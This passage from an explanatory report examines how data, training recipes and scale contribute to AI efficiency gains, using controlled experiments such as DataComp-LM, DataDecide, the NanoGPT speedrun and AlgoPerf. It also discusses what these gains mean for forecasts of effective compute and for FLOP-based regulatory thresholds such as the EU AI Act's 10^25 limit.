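Part of his evidence is that few new algorithms have made a large difference in recent years. He names two main exceptions, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and mid-training (a stage between the main training run and post-training), and says that both depend heavily on data. He also compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, which has nearly the same architecture and training set-up. Qwen3 performs far better, and he credits this almost entirely to a larger corpus that is closer to what benchmarks measure. He also cites spending on data.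 Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each have revenue of about $1 billion, and as far as he can tell most of it comes from big AI laboratories.

Millidge admits that he presents no detailed evidence and that his case is in theory "just vibes". Comparing Qwen3 with Llama 2 can't settle the question, because Qwen3 also trained on more tokens and the comparison doesn't hold compute fixed. He therefore proposes training an older and a newer recipe on both an older and a newer corpus, with the same compute each time. This would separate the contributions of data and recipe to a developer's efficiency, which a regression on published models can only estimate as a sum.

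### Seven recipes and seven corpora

A team published a larger version of this experiment in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open training recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public corpus, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of these recipes and corpora from scratch at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. Every run used the same tokeniser and a context of 2,048 tokens. For each recipe and corpus, they looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens at each budget.

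Losses on different corpora are not comparable, so the team measured capability with OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. The compute-equivalent gain by 2025, relative to the 2019 versions trained with 10^19 FLOP, was 12.0-fold for data and 3.7-fold for recipes.

The team describes the data gain as 3.24 times the recipe gain, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. Because gains multiply, counting doublings is more natural. Better data was equivalent to 3.6 doublings of compute and better recipes to 1.9, so by this measure data contributed about twice as much.

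### Are the two gains independent?

If the gains were independent, combining the newest recipe with the newest corpus would multiply them, for a total of about 44-fold. The team measured the joint gain directly at 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. The separate yearly gains, 1.24-fold for recipes and 1.51-fold for data, compound to 3.6-fold and 11.9-fold, which match the totals at 10^19 FLOP, so only the joint gain is lower than expected.

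Noise is an unlikely explanation. Using the team's error estimates and treating the errors as independent, the gap between 15 and 44 is about 2.4 standard errors. If the shortfall is real, the credit due to each side depends on which change comes first (assuming that the team measured both separate gains from the 2019 baseline):

| Order of changes | Gain credited to data | Gain credited to recipe | Data's share of the doublings |
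|---|---|---|---|
| New corpus, then new recipe | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| New recipe, then new corpus | 4.0 | 3.7 | 52% |

Data comes out ahead in both orders, but it might account for barely half of the progress or for nearly all of it.

The team bases its conclusion that the gains are mostly independent on a different calculation. They trained every combination in the seven-by-seven grid at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and modelled each score as an average plus a recipe effect plus a data effect. This model explained 88% of the variation, but most of that came from data. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, recipes alone would explain about 19%, so the unexplained 12% is more than half the recipes' share. That 12% might be noise, since the team trained each combination only once, or a real interaction between recipe and data.

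Scale is one possible cause of the shortfall. With the newest corpus, a model needs less than 10^18 FLOP to match the 2019 baseline, and modern recipes may help less at such small compute budgets. If so, the newer recipes don't need any particular corpus, but a forecaster still can't multiply the two gains.

### What 10^19 FLOP can't show

The largest compute budget in the experiment is about 1/60,000 of Chinchilla's. The team points out that many new methods are valuable mainly because they make large runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting a model into memory. Small runs don't have these problems, so these methods show no gain there. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that a few changes whose benefits grow with compute may account for much of the measured progress.

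Small runs may also exaggerate the value of clean data. The team suspects that a small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large one can absorb much more of it. Strict filtering also forces a large model to repeat its corpus many times. But small runs don't show the advantage of modern corpora's size, because at 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText contains about 9 billion.

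The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, an earlier corpus. It combines 22 sources, including medical papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, whereas OLMES tests consist mostly of questions in ordinary English. The team therefore doesn't take the result as evidence that the Pile is a bad corpus, and they expect it to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs. The Pile's gain is also extrapolated, as is the gain for GPT-NeoX, a recipe that fell behind GPT-2 at the largest budget but not at the smaller ones.

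The error estimates leave out uncertainty from tuning. The team mainly tuned the learning rate. They searched for good values at five combinations of model size and data and fitted a formula to cover the rest, but for OLMo 2 they used the values its developers had published for models of this size. Their version of the GPT-3 recipe was unstable on the Pile. Some of the 3.7-fold recipe gain could therefore come from one recipe having better settings than another.

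The results support Millidge only in part. He attributes recent gains largely to synthetic exercises, answers written by paid experts, and practice environments for reinforcement learning. The experiment includes none of these, and most of its corpora are different selections from Common Crawl, a web crawl. The experiment therefore shows that better selection of web text improved small models' results on easy tests more than better recipes did, but it leaves his claim about the leading laboratories untested.

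### DataComp-LM: one recipe, many corpora

Other researchers have built standing benchmarks that fix either the data or the method, so anyone can add a result. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) fixes the method. Participants choose training text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, and in one track they may add text from elsewhere. They then train a model with a standard recipe and test it on 53 tasks. Runs come in five sizes, from 2.0 × 10^19 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

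The organisers ran 416 experiments of their own. Scoring each web document with a simple classifier and keeping the top 10% helped most. The examples of good text used to train the classifier made a large difference. Using posts that explain things in simple terms, together with written instructions and responses, led to a score of 41.0 on CORE, compared with 35.7 using Wikipedia. CORE is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection 100. The corpus built with the better classifier is called DCLM-Baseline.

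Li and colleagues also trained models of 7 billion parameters on this corpus and on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages:

| Corpus | Training tokens | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 trillion | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8% |

Trained on half as many tokens, the DCLM-Baseline model beat the FineWeb-Edu model on both measures, so at this model size the better corpus more than made up for halving the compute. This is much stronger evidence for the effect of data quality than Li and colleagues' headline comparison, in which a 7-billion-parameter model came within three points of Llama 3 8B on MMLU with 6.6 times less compute. There, Meta's recipe was different, and Li and colleagues had added code and maths to their corpus.

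Holding the training recipe fixed doesn't remove the problem of training on the test task. A classifier trained to select instructions and explanations will pick web pages that look like questions and answers, as many of the tests do. When Li and colleagues removed the test questions they detected in the corpus, the MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked questions probably didn't cause the original gain. Familiarity with the style of the tests could still explain part of it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models do less well on code and maths.

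A corpus can also help or hurt depending on what accompanies it. When the team replaced a third of the training text with books, Wikipedia, code and similar sources, CORE rose by 2.2 points for models trained on C4 but fell by 1.2 for those trained on DCLM-Baseline, the better corpus. Testing the added sources with only one of these corpora would have given a misleading picture of their value.

### DataDecide: can a small run pick the better corpus?

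Testing every corpus at full size would take too much compute, so developers compare corpora in small runs and assume that the ranking will hold. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often it does. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, using three random seeds for each combination (a seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its data). Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips. Most of the repeated runs stopped a quarter of the way through, but those at 1 billion parameters ran to the end.

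The team then checked, for every pair of corpora, whether the one that did better in small models also did better at 1 billion parameters. With models of 150 million parameters, this was true for about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Each of these small runs takes about 2% of the compute of a large one.

A scaling law uses several model sizes and can predict that one corpus will overtake another. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions, but none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size. The curves for two corpora often crossed, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise. At 1 billion parameters, scores from runs that differed only in seed had a standard deviation of up to two points.

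How well small runs predict also depends on the test. Results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, can be predicted with about 100,000 times less compute than the target run. Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, are hardly predictable until the runs are nearly as large as the target. On two coding tests, small models almost never produce a right answer, so their scores are no use for prediction. When the team instead used the probability the models gave to the right answer, the share of correct decisions on these tests rose to about 80%. This didn't help on maths.

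An 80% success rate is useful to a developer, since many of the mistakes probably involve corpora that are nearly equal. It is less reassuring for extending the result to frontier models. The 150-million-parameter runs used about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, slightly more than the largest budget in the recipe-and-corpus experiment. Rankings based on them were wrong for a fifth of the pairs, even though the larger runs used only about fifty times as much compute. Li and colleagues report better agreement for a smaller set of ten methods. Scores at their smallest size had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from runs that used 285 times as much compute, and the correlation was 0.98 when the gap was only sixfold.

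### The NanoGPT speedrun: one corpus, many methods

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that fixes the data and lets contestants change the method. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's documentation, gives the rules. Contestants must use eight H100 chips to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from the web corpus FineWeb. They may not alter the training or test tokens but may change nearly anything else. They must also submit enough runs to show that their result is unlikely to be luck. Loss is a fair measure here because everyone predicts the same tokens.

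The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. By early 2025, contestants needed about 3 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports a later human record of 79.7 seconds and a time of 77.5 seconds by an automated research system from the company Recursive.

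The speed-up to March 2026 is 31-fold in 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year. This is a poor estimate of how fast methods are improving, because the starting point was already out of date. METR classified each record by the origin of its main idea. Ideas that contestants took directly from existing papers or software gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, ideas they adapted gave 3.0-fold, and ideas they invented gave 1.6-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. One of the invented ideas, an optimiser called Muon, was later used to train two large models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

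METR cites two longer-term analyses that start from the original 2019 GPT-2. Both find that efficiency per FLOP grew about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, well above the 1.24-fold yearly gain from recipes in the seven-by-seven experiment, which began from the same model. A likely reason is that contestants tune every detail for one model size and one target loss, while the published recipes were general designs meant for larger models.

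### Minutes are not operations

The speedrun measures time, so it rewards faster software as well as better learning. Upgrading to a new version of PyTorch, a programming library, cut the record from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that, over one period in 2025, changes to the model and its training saved a total of about 19 seconds and pure engineering saved about 9. A measure of efficiency per operation would leave out the savings from engineering.

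Fixing the tokens also excludes some real improvements. In January 2025, when the official record was about 3 minutes, one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes with a better tokeniser. The run didn't count because it changed the tokens. The gain came from a smaller vocabulary, which saved parameters and operations but didn't make the model learn more from each piece of text.

The project's founder agrees that some of the methods are unlikely to work at larger scale. He offers one test, from October 2024, in which he enlarged the version current at the time to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched GPT-2 of that size on HellaSwag for $233, while the standard code cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At 124 million parameters, the speed-up at that date was 3.4 to 3.8 times. Most of the gain therefore carried over to a model 12 times the size, although the two figures use different measures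 of success.

When nothing is held fixed, the reported gains are much larger and harder to interpret. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says the cost of matching GPT-2 on CORE fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in early 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. If computing per dollar improved 1.3-fold a year, the rate Barnett cites, then cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about 6 and everything else for a factor of about 95. That second factor combines better text, better methods and better use of the chips.

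A newer track of the speedrun holds even more of the setup constant. Contestants may change only the optimiser, its schedules, the starting parameters and a few settings, and the score is the number of training steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, and one beat the human record of 2,990 steps with 2,930. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later reported 2,726 steps, the best result from 153 attempts by 18 AI models.

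The contest doesn't count the compute spent searching for these records. The agents in the first trial used about 14,000 chip-hours to save 60 steps. Searching this hard against one target also makes it more likely that a winning change suits only that target. The reduction from 2,990 to 2,726 steps is about 9%, but a developer using another model or corpus may not get the same improvement.

### AlgoPerf: counting the tuning

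A researcher who tries a thousand settings for a new optimiser and ten for an old one will usually find that the new one is better. AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, controls for this by fixing the hardware and a varied set of workloads, each with its own model and data. Entrants supply only the training algorithm. The score depends on how quickly the algorithm reaches the target on all the workloads, so a technique that suits only one model helps little.

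*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes the first competition, which had 18 entries from 10 teams and two sets of rules. Under the first set, entrants choose in advance one range of settings to try on every workload. Distributed Shampoo won, beating the popular Adam method even in total running time. Under the second set, the algorithm must work without outside tuning, and any time it spends tuning itself counts toward its running time. The winner was a version of AdamW, a variant of Adam, that uses a method called Schedule-Free.

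The latest results, in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), cover only self-tuning algorithms and compare 13 entries on an updated version of the benchmark. An improved Schedule-Free AdamW came first, and an entry whose settings made it effectively equivalent to ordinary AdamW came second. So when tuning counts towards the same budget, a well-configured old method still beats nearly all of the new ones entered. Some of the larger gains reported for new optimisers may come from more careful tuning.

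### What control costs

Controlled experiments avoid the selection bias that Whitfill identified in published models, but the price is scale. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than any of these experiments:

| Experiment | Held fixed | Free to vary | Largest run, in FLOP | Llama 3.1 405B used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Corpus, target loss, chips | Method | 7 × 10^18 (first entry) | 5 million times as much |
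| Seven recipes and corpora | Budget, tokeniser, context length | Recipe and corpus | 10^19 | 3.8 million times as much |
| DataDecide | Recipe | Corpus | 7 × 10^20 | 54,000 times as much |
| DataComp-LM | Recipe, number of tokens | Corpus | 1.1 × 10^22 | 3,500 times as much |

The gap matters most for estimates of how large a gain is. A ranking can stay the same across scales even if the gains shrink or grow, and DataDecide and DataComp-LM provide some evidence that rankings of corpora usually do stay the same over moderate changes in scale. Neither tests whether a corpus that helps as much as doubling the compute at 10^20 FLOP still does so at 10^25. The speedrun provides one data point for methods, with a smaller gain on the enlarged model than on the original.

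The joint gain of 1.57-fold a year is well below the nearly threefold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models in 2024. The experiment probably understates the rate for the field as a whole, because it leaves out better tokenisers, longer contexts and anything that helps only large models. The higher rate may also be wrong, because estimates from published models include the effects of teacher models and practice for the tests.

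Access to data is a separate problem that larger budgets would not solve. Outside researchers can train a model on UltraFineWeb with GPT-2's recipe because both are public. They can't do the same with the corpora of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which are the ones that would contain the expert answers and practice environments in Millidge's argument. Only the companies could run that test, for instance by training models with their old recipes on their new data, and they could publish the gains without releasing any of the text.

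## How efficiency gains depend on scale and baseline, and what that means for forecasts

A gain measured in a small run predicts the gain in a large one only if the improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at every scale. The worked example with systems A and B includes this assumption because both systems have the same slope, and most published yearly rates depend on it too. But some improvements change how fast a model gets better with compute, so the gain from them depends on the size of the run.

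### When the curve gets steeper

Suppose the loss above the floor E is a/C^p under an old method and b/C^q under a new one. Solving for the compute-equivalent gain at compute C gives

gain = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain grows with compute. With p = 0.067 and q = 0.093, it grows 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. A fivefold gain at 10^18 FLOP would then become a gain of about 1,000-fold at 10^24 FLOP.

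Small tests can also make a good method look bad. With the same exponents, a method that is half as efficient as the old one at 10^17 FLOP would be slightly more efficient at 10^18.

### LSTMs and Transformers

The main evidence that this has happened comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The paper investigates which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' calendar trend implies for roughly the decade to 2023.

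The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time. They measured the compute that a Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach a fixed loss. No single change reduced that compute by a factor of two. A newer way of encoding word positions reduced it 1.44-fold, a newer activation function reduced it 1.17-fold, and the AdamW optimiser reduced it 1.67-fold compared with a simpler one.

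The gains were also smaller in combination. The team compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. For four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the prediction was 3.55-fold and the fitted curves gave 1.33-fold. (Individual training curves gave 2.7-fold, so that last figure is uncertain.)

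Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who swapped one part at a time would then overestimate how much each part had contributed.

They next trained each design at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

| Design | Loss above a floor of 1.9 |
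|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the later components give a roughly constant gain. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so the modern Transformer's advantage over it grows as the loss falls. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 3.4 above the floor and 29 times as efficient at 2.5.

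### Kaplan's balance and Chinchilla's

The second change whose benefit depends on scale is the balance between parameters and tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised using most extra compute to train larger models, and the error from following this advice grew with the compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and calculated how much compute a developer following the older advice would waste. By their equation, switching to the Chinchilla balance increases compute efficiency by a factor of about 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24.

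Those figures use the original Chinchilla coefficients. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected coefficients, the gain is about 2.4 instead of 3.7 at the study's 2023 compute level, and about 8 at 10^24. The gain still grows with scale, but more slowly. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice, which outsiders cannot check for many models.

### Rebuilding a decade of progress

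Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical notable model's compute in 2023, and combined the gains:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's balance | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | |

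Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenisers or many small inventions could fill the gap, and so could an error in either number. (Using the corrected Chinchilla coefficients would move some of the credit from the second row to the first without changing the total.)

The first row extrapolates far beyond the LSTMs the team trained. They fitted the curves to runs above 10^16 FLOP, and their largest LSTM used only about 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the LSTM's exponent is based on roughly a tenfold range of compute. An LSTM matching the 2023 model would need 3,360 times 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^25, which is roughly 400 million times the compute of their largest LSTM.

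Small errors in the slope greatly change an estimate extrapolated this far. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the two main changes still supplied most of it. The estimate also depends on how well each model was tuned. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers, but the team found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that a better-tuned LSTM might scale better than theirs did.

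The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute over the range tested, but weak evidence for any particular multiplier at frontier scale. They also provide little evidence about data or post-training, which the team didn't test.

### Exponential progress, or none

A gain that grows with scale makes the rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts Transformer and then invents nothing for four years, but increases training compute 4.1-fold each year. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain over a dense Transformer. They calculate that the gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. If it starts at 1,000, the record looks like this:

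| Year | Training compute (first year = 1) | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 4,330 | 2 |
| 4 | 283 | 7,060 | 2 |

An analyst who uses the LSTM as the baseline would report that software efficiency rose sevenfold, while one who uses the dense Transformer would report no progress. Both would be right by the usual definition, but the developer used the same method throughout, and the model would not have improved if compute had stayed at its first-year level.

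The gain from mixture of experts may not be constant either. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain grows with compute. If either is right, the values in the last column should rise too.

Using the larger figures in the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, the same article estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training compute grew. It estimates that if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the doubling time would have been about 13 months, with nearly all of that slower progress coming from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

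### Projecting effective compute

Forecasters usually multiply the growth in training compute by the growth in software efficiency. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 3,400-fold in three years. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, effective compute grows 125,000-fold in three years. At the threefold rate, reaching that level would take another 16 months.

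The uncertainty is even wider than this. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, which compounds to between 8-fold and 125,000-fold over the three years.

Capability forecasts based on these numbers can differ far less than the numbers themselves. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 10 points a year while compute grew fivefold each year. A forecaster who believes software progress is threefold a year infers that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 8.5 points, while one who believes it is tenfold a year infers 5.9 points. Both have fitted the same history, so both predict another 10 points next year if nothing changes.

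A third forecaster might think that software gains appear only because compute keeps growing. That forecaster also predicts 10 points. The disagreement shows up when compute growth slows:

| Belief about software progress | Points a year if compute grows 5-fold | If it grows 1.5-fold | If it stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year, whatever happens to compute | 10 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| 10-fold a year, whatever happens to compute | 10 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
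| Depends entirely on growth in compute | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |

Crediting progress to the wrong input therefore does little harm to a forecast while the inputs keep growing together. If one input slows, the error shows up in the forecast, and the choice between 3 and 10 then matters less than whether software would keep improving at the same rate.

### A slowdown in compute

There are practical reasons to expect compute scaling to slow down. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger investments take longer to turn into working chips. A laboratory that invests less than $30 million in compute can rent chips almost immediately. An investment of about $3 billion requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years to build, and one of about $300 billion would require a new chip factory, which takes four to five years.

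Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the consequences. They measure capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given success rate. In their model the horizon depends on effective compute. Software efficiency improves through experiments, and experiments need compute. After a short adjustment,

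growth rate of software efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ is the return to running more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. An appendix uses an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With that value, software improves about 4.6-fold a year if compute grows fivefold, but only about 1.5-fold if compute grows 1.5-fold. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the horizon's growth rate.

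The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI agents are forecast to reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after growth slows.

The forecast dates are somewhat outdated. They are based on a time horizon that doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. The dependence on compute is the more lasting part of the argument, but the evidence for it is mixed.

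Whitfill and colleagues tested the prediction that a given percentage increase in training compute lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage at every scale. Across 30 data points from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after they adjusted for an inefficient balance of parameters and tokens. The trend still flattened somewhat at the highest compute levels, and when they accounted for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

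But this check tests only how capability responds to training compute. It doesn't test whether software progress would slow if laboratories had less compute for experiments, which is the assumption behind much of the delay. Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of his catalogued innovations on eight H100s, which suggests that some progress would continue. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference by itself, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

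### Automated research on a fixed stock of chips

The model also rules out, by assumption, what forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems do AI research that improves their software. The better software makes them smarter or lets them run on less compute, so they can do more research without any more chips.

This feedback accelerates only if r, the return to research effort, is greater than 1, where doubling all the research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Each round of improvement then makes a larger one possible. If r is less than 1, the process gradually dies out. In Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho reports that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

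He thinks those estimates contain two errors with opposite effects on r. They assume that software efficiency grows threefold a year, while his own best guess is tenfold. He says correcting this would raise r several-fold, but if research effort is unchanged, the ratio of the logarithms gives a factor of only 2.1. The estimates also attribute to research gains that may have come from running a few old ideas at larger scale. If most gains came that way, the true r is much lower, and automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run short of improvements.

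Ho suggests that AI researchers might get around this bottleneck by finding methods that work far better at existing scales, finding many small improvements, or building better training data. He notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If so, gains from data could continue after compute stops growing, although they may also depend on scale.

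He concludes that compute bottlenecks make an explosion less likely than he used to think, but still puts the chance of something like a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at around 15%. Forethought's article gives both sides another reason for doubt. If each level of compute makes different methods worthwhile, the rate of discovery at past levels is a poor guide to the rate at the next.

### Laws that count FLOP

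Some laws also depend on how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities", and so as posing systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the resulting duties, which include assessing and mitigating the risks and reporting serious incidents. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

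A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a fixed level of capability only if software efficiency doesn't change. Suppose regulators chose 10^25 FLOP because of what a model trained with that much compute could do. If efficiency triples every year, developers need only 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to reach the same capability three years later. If it rises tenfold a year, they need 10^22 FLOP, about as much as DataComp-LM's largest runs used. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that dangerous models might eventually be trained on clusters too small to monitor.

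If many efficiency gains appear only in large training runs, capability at a fixed number of FLOP rises more slowly than yearly rates of efficiency improvement suggest. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this point to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. If efficiency tripled each year, developers under the cap would match the efficiency-adjusted compute of DeepSeek-V3 in about 13 months. If progress at fixed compute is slower, the cap stays effective for longer, and the proposal's ban on research into better algorithms is less necessary.

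Other criticisms concern compute that the threshold does not count. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing regime attaches duties to inference. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to build a frontier model while staying under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or using more compute per answer.

The case for counting FLOP is mainly practical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends it as an objective measure that lets regulators intervene early, though it concedes that better algorithms will soon make any fixed number out of date. Before training a model, a developer knows the planned compute but not the model's capabilities, as the Act notes in *Recital 112* (published by Mishcon de Reya). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that developers of smaller models avoid the regulatory burden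 altogether.

The EU rule also allows exceptions to its numerical threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also apply the classification to a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters and "the quality or size of the data set". The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls the threshold "initial" and says that capability benchmarks should supplement it. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect changes such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient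 hardware.

People disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold because it can serve two purposes. Better software is a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch every model above a certain level of danger, while growing budgets are a reason to raise it if the aim is to supervise only the few most advanced developers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold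 within months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.
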